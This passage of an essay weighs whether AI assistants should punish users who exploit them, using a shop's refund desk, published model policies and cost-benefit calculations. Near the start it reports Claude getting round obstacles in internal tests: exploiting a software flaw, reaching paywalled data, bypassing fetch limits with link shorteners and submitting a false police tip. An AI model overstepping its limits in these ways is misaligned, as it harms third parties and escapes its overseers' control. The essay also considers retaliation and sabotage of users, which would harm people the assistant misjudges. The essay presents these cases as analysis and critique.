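- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting at data that was behind a fee or an access token
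- using link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages

Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it landed on a site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

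Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The website had marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

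No user was exploiting anyone in this case, and a test on random web pages differs from a refund desk, where a shop counts its money every evening. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly companies catch dishonest customers. But it gives reason to doubt that a provider will soon notice whatever its model does, even in the provider's own tests.

That assumption matters more for a punitive assistant than for a forgiving one. If a forgiving assistant pays a false claim and nobody notices for 72 days, the shop loses some money. An assistant trained to penalize liars might report an honest customer to the police on purpose, with a better-written tip that gets past the spam filter. With oversight that slow, an innocent person would face the consequences for ten weeks. The episode is a good reason to block such forms in advance, because the instructions left a gap that a software rule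 could have closed.

### Agents that nobody oversees

Some agents have no provider monitoring them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations or ban anybody. Supporters of retaliation could argue that it is appropriate here because nobody else can penalize exploitation, so a penalty from the agent itself would prevent more of it than it would where a provider already enforces its rules well.

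Many such systems still have an operator who can deter exploitation. If the linen shop runs an open-weight model on its own server, it can still cap refunds, keep records, close accounts and hear complaints. But it no longer has a provider to notice that the same person is cheating 50 shops. Payment companies could help detect such people, as Stripe does for sign-ups, and so could the shared databases of repeat offenders that Kodali recommended. In the model by Sigmund and colleagues, self-interested people can set up such a shared institution without any higher authority, provided it also penalizes those who don't help pay for it.

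A person who runs a model at home is both its user and its operator. Retaliation can't deter them for long, because they can delete the conversation, restore an earlier copy or retrain the model until it stops. A punitive disposition would survive mainly in models run by people who hadn't noticed it or who liked it, and they could use it against others.

The hardest case is an agent that deals with strangers while its owner pays no attention, like the one that attacked Shambaugh. Such an agent may have no spending limit, and no one may be reading its logs. Retaliation might prevent more exploitation here than in any other case, but the victims of that retaliation would also be the least protected, because nobody would check whether the agent had accused the right person and its developer couldn't fix every downloaded copy with an update.

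Such an agent can still protect itself by less harmful means. It can ask for payment first, work only with permissions its owner would not mind losing, and refuse to deal again with anyone who cheated it. Refusing further business gives regular partners a reason to be honest, and someone the agent has misjudged can find another trading partner. The agent's software could have low spending limits and logging switched on by default, so that an inattentive owner would keep these protections unless they made an effort to remove them.

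## Choosing how the assistant itself responds

Even if the linen shop leaves every penalty to its staff, its assistant still has to reply to the customer who sent the fake photo. It will send similar replies to honest customers it wrongly suspects, so the reply has to suit honest and dishonest customers alike.

### The case for conditional engagement

Lange and colleagues make the best-developed argument against unconditional friendliness. They think an assistant's support should depend on how the user behaves. They compare the assistant to a friend or colleague because some people now use the same one for months or years. If someone is abusive to a service worker, a friend may object or keep their distance for a while, even though the abuse wasn't aimed at the friend.

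The paper gives three reasons for holding users to account. The first is to protect the user. An assistant that never comments on someone's heavy drinking may miss a chance to help prevent harm. The second is that users may carry habits over into their relationships with people. A user who gets used to an assistant without boundaries may expect the same of people, and one who insults it every day without consequence may come to find insults normal. The third is to protect other people, as when a user says they want to make a deepfake pornographic image of someone.

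Refund fraud fits the third reason best, since the shop loses money. The drinker in the first isn't exploiting anyone.

| Response | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing | Engages less, or gives more basic support | Takes a more neutral tone after offensive language |
| Disengaging | Refuses certain requests | Gives no advice on cheating in an exam |
| Discouraging | Gives corrective feedback or prompts the user to reflect | Argues against a planned acid attack |

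The assistant would go beyond distancing or mild discouragement only after a clear violation or a pattern of bad behavior. The authors present this gradual approach as a moral position rather than an empirical finding, and call for research on when to use such responses.

A forgiving assistant could do most of this, because refusing a request or arguing against a plan is meant to stop something from happening. But the authors include sanctions in their idea of accountability and don't say whether a sanction may aim to make the user worse off. In the experiment with Chinese students, participants cooperated more with fair agents than with agents that always cooperated. This gives conditional engagement some indirect support, but the fair agents weren't holding anyone to account.

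### Whether rudeness to machines spreads to people

An assistant can address many dangers to users and third parties by refusing or offering help. Spillover differs because it gives an assistant a reason to react even when the user's behavior harms nobody in the conversation. If customers who cheated an assistant without consequence went on to cheat people, the harm from forgiving them would far exceed the shop's losses on refunds.

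Lange and colleagues offer no data on this. They cite a philosophical book, Shannon Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues*, to support the idea that users might stop expecting boundaries from people. On abusive language, they cite a study of communication breakdowns between families and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which they say shows that assistants shape what users expect of communication. That finding does not show that people who swear at Alexa become ruder to their colleagues.

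The economic games are only indirectly relevant. American players took advantage of an AI far more often than of a person and felt less guilty about it, which suggests that they applied a different standard to machines. If people keep those standards separate, bad habits with AI may not carry over to how they treat each other. But the researchers didn't test whether players who had exploited an AI then treated the next person worse. Finding that people who abuse assistants also abuse people wouldn't show that one causes the other, since they may have been abusive before they used an assistant.

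A better test would randomly assign people to one of three assistants for several months. One would stay friendly whatever the user did, one would calmly refuse to continue while the user was abusive, and one would retaliate. The researchers would then compare how the three groups treated a human stranger. The retaliating assistant matters because spillover could also be a reason not to retaliate. If people pick up habits from assistants, a user whose assistant retaliates could learn that retaliation is normal.

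Spillover is plausible, but no one has measured it yet. The possibility gives providers some reason to keep their assistants from rewarding abuse with extra attention or concessions, but calmly setting a boundary would be enough to do that.

### When distancing becomes secretly worse service

Lange and colleagues allow an assistant to give "lower-level support" to uncooperative or disrespectful users. How much this matters depends on what the assistant leaves out.

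Suppose a rude customer asks how to get red wine out of a linen sheet. A curt assistant could reply, "Blot it, rinse it in cold water, and don't tumble dry it until the stain is gone." The reply is unsympathetic but includes everything the customer needs. If the assistant left out the dryer warning because the customer had been rude, the customer wouldn't notice the omission as they would a curt tone, and the heat could set the stain.

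The paper addresses part of this problem. It recommends a gentle transition or a brief explanation where possible, because a sudden change in behavior may jar users. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, is stricter. It requires Claude to be open about withholding help, and says Claude should avoid giving a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why.

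OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT and the company's other models, illustrates the same idea with an assistant whose developer allows only metric units. A user asks how far away the sun is in miles. In the recommended answer, the assistant says it can't use miles and gives the distance as about 150 million kilometers. OpenAI counts giving the kilometers without comment as a violation because, even though the number is correct, it could mislead the user.

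A model can also give rude users worse answers even if nobody intended it to. Lange and colleagues cite a study across several languages which found that AI models' responsiveness varies with the politeness of the prompt. A provider could check for this by asking its assistant the same questions politely and rudely and comparing the accuracy and completeness of the answers. A difference in tone might be acceptable, but rude customers should get the warning about the dryer as often as polite ones.

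### Whose norms, and which users

An assistant that holds users to norms needs to know which norms apply. Lange and colleagues don't supply a list, because they think norms depend on culture and context. They ask only for a minimal set. In their example, a frustrated user might get a more patient reply where people value emotional expression, and a more neutral or corrective one where they value restraint.

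The assistant would often have to guess which of these settings it was in. Two customers could send the same angry sentence and get different treatment because of their names or grammar. OpenAI requires its models to apply the same standards across similar situations and not to favor people because of protected traits. Models can still adapt to context under these rules, but a guess about someone's culture based on their name would be hard to defend.

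The paper concedes that the problem is worse for general-purpose assistants, which have no defined role. An assistant at a refund desk has a defined role, so the shop could write a single rule for everybody. For example, the assistant might close a chat after a threat against staff, but not because a customer swears about a late parcel.

Distressed users are a harder case. Lange and colleagues suggest a more neutral, less conversational tone for users who show signs of unhealthy attachment to an assistant, but this could mean that the assistant withdraws from people because they are lonely. In a similar case, when a user says they are developing romantic feelings for the assistant, OpenAI recommends a warm reply that doesn't suggest the relationship is special or exclusive. OpenAI's models should never quit or change the subject in conversations about mental health. If a user mentions suicide,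 replying that the assistant isn't comfortable with the topic counts as a violation.

The paper's qualifications would rule out the worst outcomes. It warns that simply disengaging may be wrong in morally complex situations, and it recommends that developers consult vulnerable users. But an assistant can make an exception for distress only if it notices the distress, and a furious message about $80 may be the only sign that someone can't pay their rent. Anger alone is therefore a poor reason to respond coldly. In one of OpenAI's examples, an increasingly frustrated user complains about hearing both sides of every issue. The recommended reply accepts the complaint and changes approach without remarking on the user's tone.

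### What the published rules ask of a model

Anthropic wants Claude to treat a reply as a policy, because many people with different intentions send similar messages. Claude's constitution gives the example of 1,000 users who ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. If a request has catastrophic potential, Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. But it can help with other requests even if most people asking mean harm, when they could do little damage or the others would benefit a lot.

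This last point supports forgiveness in the linen shop. Suppose 1,000 customers ask how to wash a duvet cover just after the assistant has refused them a refund, and 900 of them lied about their sheets. Correct washing advice would still cost the shop almost nothing. Bad advice would damage the covers of the 100 honest customers and recover no money from the other 900.

The constitution also allows Claude to be cautious after a warning sign. If someone asks how to whittle a knife so that they can kill their sister, Claude should refuse, and it may stay wary for the rest of the interaction even if the user claims to have been joking.

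Anthropic also tells Claude that it doesn't have to be the last line of defense, because the company and its operators should have their own safeguards. An assistant trained on this view can leave doubtful cases to staff. An assistant that believed nobody else would stop a cheating user would have more reason to act against that user.

The constitution conflicts with conditional engagement over moral correction. Lange and colleagues want assistants to guide disrespectful users towards better behavior. Anthropic counts it as a fault to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance or to cite bad intentions unnecessarily. Both positions can support the same response to the acid attack, where the danger is obvious, but they call for different responses to a customer who is merely rude. Anthropic's position suits a refund desk better, since a lecture on manners wouldn't protect the shop's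 money and would insult a customer whose sheets really were torn.

Other rules limit what an operator can ask for. By default, Claude should preserve users' basic dignity and ignore any instruction to demean them against their wishes. It also shouldn't manipulate them against their own interests, for instance with threats or false urgency. If the shop closes accounts after repeated fraud, its assistant can mention this. An invented warning about the police would break the rule, even if it deterred customers.

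Anthropic prefers judgment to rigid rules partly because a narrow habit might change a model's wider character. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't help the user, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to be cold whenever a user is rude could have a similar effect. This concern rests on Anthropic's present understanding, not on a measured effect of such a rule.

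The *Model Spec* contains a case close to the linen shop's. A company's assistant may not give refunds, which only staff in a store can approve, and its instructions are confidential. A user demands to see the instructions. The assistant declines and offers to help with something else. When the user then asks whether it can give refunds, it still answers truthfully that a store associate has to approve them, despite the earlier attempt to extract its instructions.

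OpenAI allows one exception to honesty based on the user's conduct. As a last resort, a model may deviate from the truth when a user is clearly acting in bad faith to trick it into revealing its instructions. The exception protects confidential information and doesn't generally permit the model to mislead people who behave badly.

These examples come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. The summaries list no change to refusals or to the treatment of hostile users. An earlier update, in September 2025, replaced the previous refusal style with "safe completion", which OpenAI expected to make its models more helpful and more open about their limits.

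A company's models don't always follow its written rules. When OpenAI tested its models against the *Model Spec*, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests covered everything from safety to tone, so the compliance rate for refusals could be higher or lower. A shop should therefore test how its own assistant behaves after catching someone in a lie, whatever rules its provider has published.

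### What it means to end a conversation

Anthropic designed its assistant's ability to end a chat to inconvenience the user very little, even though ending a chat may seem like the most severe thing an assistant can do in a conversation. The company created the feature mainly as part of its research on AI welfare. It is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and it treats the ability to leave an abusive conversation as an easy precaution in case they do.

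The decision followed tests of Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic calls apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to leave if it could. These reactions appeared mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals. They don't establish that the model felt anything, but the case for the feature requires only a small chance that it did. In the current constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be able to set boundaries in interactions it finds distressing, and describes the feature as a step it took partly for Claude's wellbeing.

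A user whose chat has ended can't send another message in it, but their other conversations aren't affected. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic added this option so that people wouldn't lose important long-running conversations. Someone who wanted to punish abusive users would have left it out, because losing a long conversation is the only part that would hurt.

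For the same reason, a cheat would lose only a few seconds, so the feature can't deter much. In its announcement, Anthropic gives no figures on how often Claude ends chats and predicts only that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature. According to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, its reporter tried to provoke the model into ending the chat, but it kept responding. One failed attempt can't show how often Claude uses the feature, though it fits Anthropic's description of a last resort.

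Anthropic introduced the feature in its own consumer chat apps, so a linen shop that built its assistant on Claude might have to create its own way to close a chat. If it did, it should also give customers a way to return.

### Handling the false refund claim

The assistant can begin by protecting the asset, here the $80 refund. It holds the refund while it checks the claim or passes it to staff. It leaves everything else alone, so any pillowcases the customer also ordered ship as usual. Freezing the pillowcases too, or holding the refund after the customer has proved that the sheets are torn, would be punitive.

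Next, the assistant refuses openly. It could write, "I can't approve this refund from the photo you sent." The customer then knows the decision and can contest it. It would be a warning sign if the assistant kept saying the claim was "still under review" after rejecting it, because an honest customer might wait for weeks and miss the deadline for returning the sheets. It would also be a bad sign if the assistant answered the customer's later questions less accurately.

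The explanation needs more care, because it can help a cheat. If the assistant reveals that it found an AI watermark, the next fake photo won't have one. The constitution lets Claude keep its reasons to itself where that is prudent, but an honest customer needs to know how to correct a mistake. The assistant can do both by naming the evidence that would settle the claim, such as a short video call or the return of the sheets at the shop's expense. An honest customer can provide it, and a liar learns little about what made the assistant suspicious. The explanation becomes punitive when the assistant dwells on the customer's character or threatens something the shop wouldn't do.

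Many claims will end there. If the customer keeps repeating the demand without new evidence, the assistant can refer the case to an employee, and if the messages become abusive, it can close the chat. Before closing it, the assistant should tell the customer how to reach a person and how to appeal, if the shop allows appeals. If the customer may be in danger, the assistant should keep the chat open, set the refund aside, and give them contact details for emergency services or a crisis line.

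A referral should contain the photo, the order number and what the customer wrote, and should label the assistant's suspicion as a suspicion. The referral becomes punitive if the assistant leaves out evidence in the customer's favor or recommends a ban to teach the customer a lesson. Closing the chat becomes punitive if it cuts the customer off from unrelated help, such as with a delivery due that afternoon.

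A liar loses little more than time from any of this. Any further penalty, such as an inspection fee, is up to the shop's staff. The assistant can state the shop's rules accurately but doesn't add its own punishment.

When the customer comes back, the assistant starts afresh unless the shop's records give it a reason to be cautious. A useful record might note that the shop refused a damage claim on March 3 because the photo carried an AI watermark and the customer declined a video call. Staff can check such an entry, correct it and delete it after a set time. If the assistant has its own memory, it shouldn't keep a private list of suspects there, because neither the staff nor the customer could correct the list.

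The record doesn't justify a colder greeting or a slower answer about delivery times. A label such as "dishonest customer" would be a sign that the record had become a punishment, because it would stay attached to the person in every later conversation without helping the assistant know what to check.

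## Comparing the policies with numbers

A provider deciding whether its model should also retaliate has to weigh what retaliation would save across all its users against the harm it would do to them. Nobody has measured several of these quantities, so any figure in this calculation without a source is invented.

### A billion conversations

Suppose a provider's assistants hold a billion conversations a year. Users exploit the assistant in 0.5% of them (5 million), at an average cost of $2 each, so losses without any controls would be $10 million. The provider's limits, checks and bans stop 60% of this, which leaves $4 million. If retaliation deters a quarter of the remaining exploitation, it saves $1 million a year.

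The assistant will also punish some honest users by mistake. Suppose each wrongful punishment does $5 of harm. If it happens in 0.1% of the 995 million honest conversations, the harm is about $5 million, and retaliation loses about $4 million a year. If it happens in 0.01% of them, the harm is about $0.5 million, and retaliation gains about $0.5 million. Retaliation breaks even at 200,000 wrongful punishments a year, or about one in 5,000 honest conversations.

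A punitive disposition might also lead to a severe outcome, such as thousands of copies harming honest people at once. Suppose that would cost $10 billion. According to Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, US agencies valued preventing one death at about $9 million, so $10 billion is comparable to about 1,100 deaths. The full calculation is then

yearly gain = losses left after provider controls × share that retaliation deters
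− honest conversations × share wrongly punished × harm per wrongful punishment
− added yearly probability of the severe outcome × its cost

If retaliation raised the yearly probability of the severe outcome by 1 in 20,000, the last line would come to $500,000 and cancel the gain. This break-even probability depends heavily on how much each exploitative conversation costs.

| Average loss per exploitative conversation | Break-even if 0.01% of honest conversations are punished | Break-even if 0.1% are punished |
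|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 in 20,000 | Retaliation already loses |
| $8 | 1 in 2,900 | Retaliation already loses |
| $20 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 105 |

At $200 and the lower error rate, the gain from retaliation is about $99.5 million before counting any severe outcome, so retaliation would be worthwhile unless it made a disaster quite likely.

That result assumes a mistaken penalty still does only $5 of harm. But an assistant that can lose $200 in an average exploitative conversation has more authority than one that can lose $2, so its mistaken penalties would probably do more harm. If that harm also rose a hundredfold, to $500, the gain from retaliation would fall to about $50 million at the lower error rate, and retaliation would lose almost $400 million at the higher one.

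Retaliation would prevent a quarter of the 40% of losses that current controls miss, which is a tenth of the original losses. The provider could also save that much by improving its controls to stop 70% of losses instead of 60%. If it did both, retaliation would save $75 million instead of $100 million.

### Which inputs decide the result

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method policy analysts use when people can't agree on how likely different futures are. The analysts test a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then look for the assumptions that separate success from failure.

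One example is a US program that backed private insurance against terrorism. Analysts varied 17 inputs to see when the program would save taxpayers money. The two that mattered most were the chance of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the program would cost taxpayers money because they assumed Congress would pay those owners nothing. Almost any other assumption about those payments would have reversed their conclusion.

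The table applies the same approach on a small scale. It starts from the case in which retaliation gains $0.5 million, changes one input at a time, and leaves out the severe outcome.

| Input | Starting value | Less favorable to retaliation | More favorable to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $2 | $0.50: loses $0.2 million | $200: gains $99.5 million |
| Exploitative conversations | 0.5% | 0.1%: loses $0.3 million | 2%: gains $3.5 million |
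| Losses stopped by controls | 60% | 90%: loses $0.2 million | 30%: gains $1.3 million |
| Remaining losses deterred | 25% | 5%: loses $0.3 million | 50%: gains $1.5 million |
| Honest conversations punished | 0.01% | 0.1%: loses $4 million | 0.001%: gains $1 million |
| Harm per wrongful punishment | $5 | $80: loses $7 million | $1: gains $0.9 million |

Any one of the six can turn the gain into a loss, but only the average loss can make the gain large.

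Real figures exist for quantities close to some of these inputs. For the average loss, the closest is the $8 of computing time per abusive trial that Stripe's numbers imply, though an assistant's penalties would hardly affect fraud at sign-up. For provider controls, a comparison comes from the British trade body UK Finance (2026), which reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorized payment fraud in 2025. With controls that good, the gain from retaliation would halve to about $0.25 million. But the 70p figure covers only payments the account holder didn't make, and talking an assistant into a refund is more like tricking account holders into sending the money themselves.

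Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a partly comparable figure for the error rate. It describes a filter that blocks dangerous requests, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a month of real use, the filter refused 0.05% of harmless queries, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. If an assistant punished honest users at the 0.05% rate, retaliation would lose about $1.5 million a year in the $2 case.

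A punitive assistant would probably make more errors than the filter. The filter screens for a narrow range of content, while the assistant would have to judge whether someone was lying. The 0.05% is also a rate per query, and a conversation usually contains several queries. A provider could lower the error rate by penalizing only the clearest cases, but that would deter fewer people.

There are no data on what share of exploitation retaliation would deter, or on how much it would raise the chance of a severe outcome. Retaliation has no benefit unless it deters some exploitation, and a large enough increase in that chance could cancel a benefit of any size.

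### Errors that change the answer

Comparing retaliation with no enforcement at all is one of the mistakes that make it look far better than it is, because providers already ban users, and Anthropic bans millions of them. With that comparison, retaliation would appear to account for a quarter of the full $10 million, and its gain at the lower error rate would be $2 million instead of $0.5 million.

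Another mistake is to count attempts as losses. British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2025, while actual losses were £703.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). Counting both as the cost of fraud would overstate it more than threefold. In the calculation for the assistant, the $2 has to be an average over all exploitative conversations, including those in which the user gets nothing. If $2 were the loss only when a trick worked, and 40% of tricks worked, retaliation would save just $0.4 million and would lose money overall even at the lower error rate.

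The most serious mistake is treating laboratory defection rates as fraud rates. Replacing the 0.5% in the calculation with the 66% from the American Trust game would raise the gain from $0.5 million to about $132 million, even though every player in that game had a chance to profit and most users never do.

Critics of retaliation can make a similar mistake by using the total risk from AI instead of the part that retaliation would add. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those estimates suggest that $10 billion may be too low for the severe outcome, but they don't show how much a punitive shop assistant would add to any of the 18 risks.

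### When nobody knows the probability

A break-even probability is the probability of disaster at which the decision would change, so calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the disaster is. Sunstein, a legal scholar who led the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, recommends this approach when a regulator can't quantify a cost or benefit.

Sunstein's main example is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The expected cost was $546 million to $620 million, and the benefits that the Department of Transportation could measure were $265 million to $396 million. The department went ahead because of benefits it hadn't measured, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child. For the rule to break even, those benefits had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. He notes that the department never did this calculation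 formally.

He advises regulators to look for upper and lower bounds, and for similar cases that someone has already valued, so that break-even analysis doesn't become guesswork. If they find neither, he says they should specify what information is missing and under what conditions the policy would be justified. Regulators would have to do this for retaliation, because no study gives an upper bound for the risk it adds, and the nearest cases, such as models trained on insecure code, differ too much from a limited deterrent to supply one.

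Even a rough range for the added risk would help. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains that break-even analysis works when people know the range a quantity falls in, even if they don't know where in that range it lies. Suppose researchers showed that retaliation adds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of the $10 billion outcome. The expected cost would be $1 million to $10 million a year, so retaliation would fail the break-even test in the $2 case and pass it easily in the $200 case.

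If nobody can give even a range for the probabilities, some philosophers favor the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls thought this reasonable when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about what they could gain from the riskier option, and that option's worst outcome is unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner added that the worst outcome must also be realistic.

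In the $2 case, retaliation comes close to meeting Rawls's conditions. A gain of $0.5 million means little to a company that handles a billion conversations, so the company could easily give it up to avoid an unacceptable outcome. A gain of $99.5 million is harder to give up. Also, maximin favors forgiveness only if its worst outcome is better than that of retaliation, which isn't obvious. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes this objection to strict precaution in general, arguing that a rule against taking risks forbids every option when all of them, including doing nothing, carry some risk.

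A provider can also choose a policy that is easy to change. Lempert and colleagues helped a Californian water agency test its 25-year plan against 200 possible futures, and the plan became too expensive in nearly 120 of them. When the agency kept the same first steps but planned to check supply every five years and respond to shortfalls, the number fell to about 30. A provider could start with a forgiving assistant, track the losses that get past its controls, and decide in advance what level of losses would lead it to test penalties on a small scale.

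### Small probabilities on both sides

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can justify almost anything. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magical powers to repay him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected return is now 100 happy days for giving up one, so he hands over his wallet.

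A critic of retaliation could also inflate the stakes. Raising the cost of a severe outcome from $10 billion to $10 trillion lowers the break-even probability in the $2 case from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million. But a supporter of retaliation can imagine that assistants that forgive exploitation teach whole societies to cheat until nobody trusts anyone. With stakes that high on both sides, a tiny difference between the two guesses determines which policy looks better.

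The expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% over five years, or about 2% a year. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, retaliation would only have to raise that risk by about one part in 4,000 to cancel the $0.5 million gain. Lowering the risk by the same amount would double the gain. Nobody can estimate the effect of a shop assistant's behavior on the risk of catastrophe that precisely.

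*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) offers a way to decide which small risks to ignore. Pascal may disregard the mugger's promise to reward him for handing over his wallet, because some other stranger is just as likely to reward him for keeping it. The two possibilities cancel out, and the mugger misleads Pascal by mentioning only one. A small risk with no such counterpart still counts. For example, Pascal should step away from a man who might knock him out, because moving away makes that less likely.

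By this test, the collapse of trust and the most far-fetched stories about vengeful machines probably offset each other. But a provider can't dismiss the risk that many copies of a punitive assistant will make the same mistake, because when copies of a forgiving assistant share a mistake, the result is mostly extra refunds. A 1 in 20,000 chance is also too large to dismiss as absurd, since Sunstein describes agencies valuing the removal of a smaller risk, a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, at $90 per person.

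The worry that a spiteful goal might survive into much more powerful systems is harder to classify. It resembles the argument in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some such risks have counterparts that cancel them, but they don't claim that all do. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. That advice applies to both sides here, since an estimate of the added risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

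### What forgiveness could cost at worst

Forgiveness also has a tail risk, a small chance of very large harm. If an assistant keeps helping someone after a bad request, that person could use it to prepare an attack. Anthropic's September report covers suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware sellers and people seeking help with biological misuse, so this risk is at least as concrete as the risk from a punitive disposition.

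A forgiving assistant can still prevent harm by refusing requests, provided it recognizes the danger and the user needs its help. It can't do this when each request looks harmless, and refusing may not be enough when the danger lies outside the conversation.

Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had closed the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June. OpenAI's O'Leary (2026) wrote to a Canadian minister that an automated system had detected the account and people had then reviewed it. They saw no credible and imminent planning, so they didn't tell the police. The suspect also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public.

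Stopping the conversations was therefore not enough. But the gaps OpenAI set out to close were in central oversight. It has loosened its criteria for contacting the police and would now report the account, and it has promised to get better at recognizing banned users who return. No one knows whether a report in June would have prevented the killings. Looser criteria will also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone, and the comparison should include that harm.

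Retaliation by the assistant would probably have added little, since losing the account was already a harsher penalty than most that a chatbot could impose. The groups in Anthropic's report are unlikely to be easier to deter, because the most persistent of them constantly test the company's safeguards and look for ways around them. The prospect of a penalty might frighten off an amateur, but so could a warning that the provider reports threats to the police.

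If retaliation lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by 1 in 20,000 beyond what refusals, bans and reports achieve, it would offset an equal risk from the AI's disposition to punish. There is no evidence of an effect that large, but none rules it out.

Sabotage would be the most plausible way for an assistant to do more than refuse. If it gave false instructions to someone it believed was making a weapon, it might stop an attack that a refusal would only have delayed. That would be prevention, so it wouldn't require a disposition to punish. But if the assistant misjudged the user, it could endanger a safety officer by giving them false instructions for containing the same substance.
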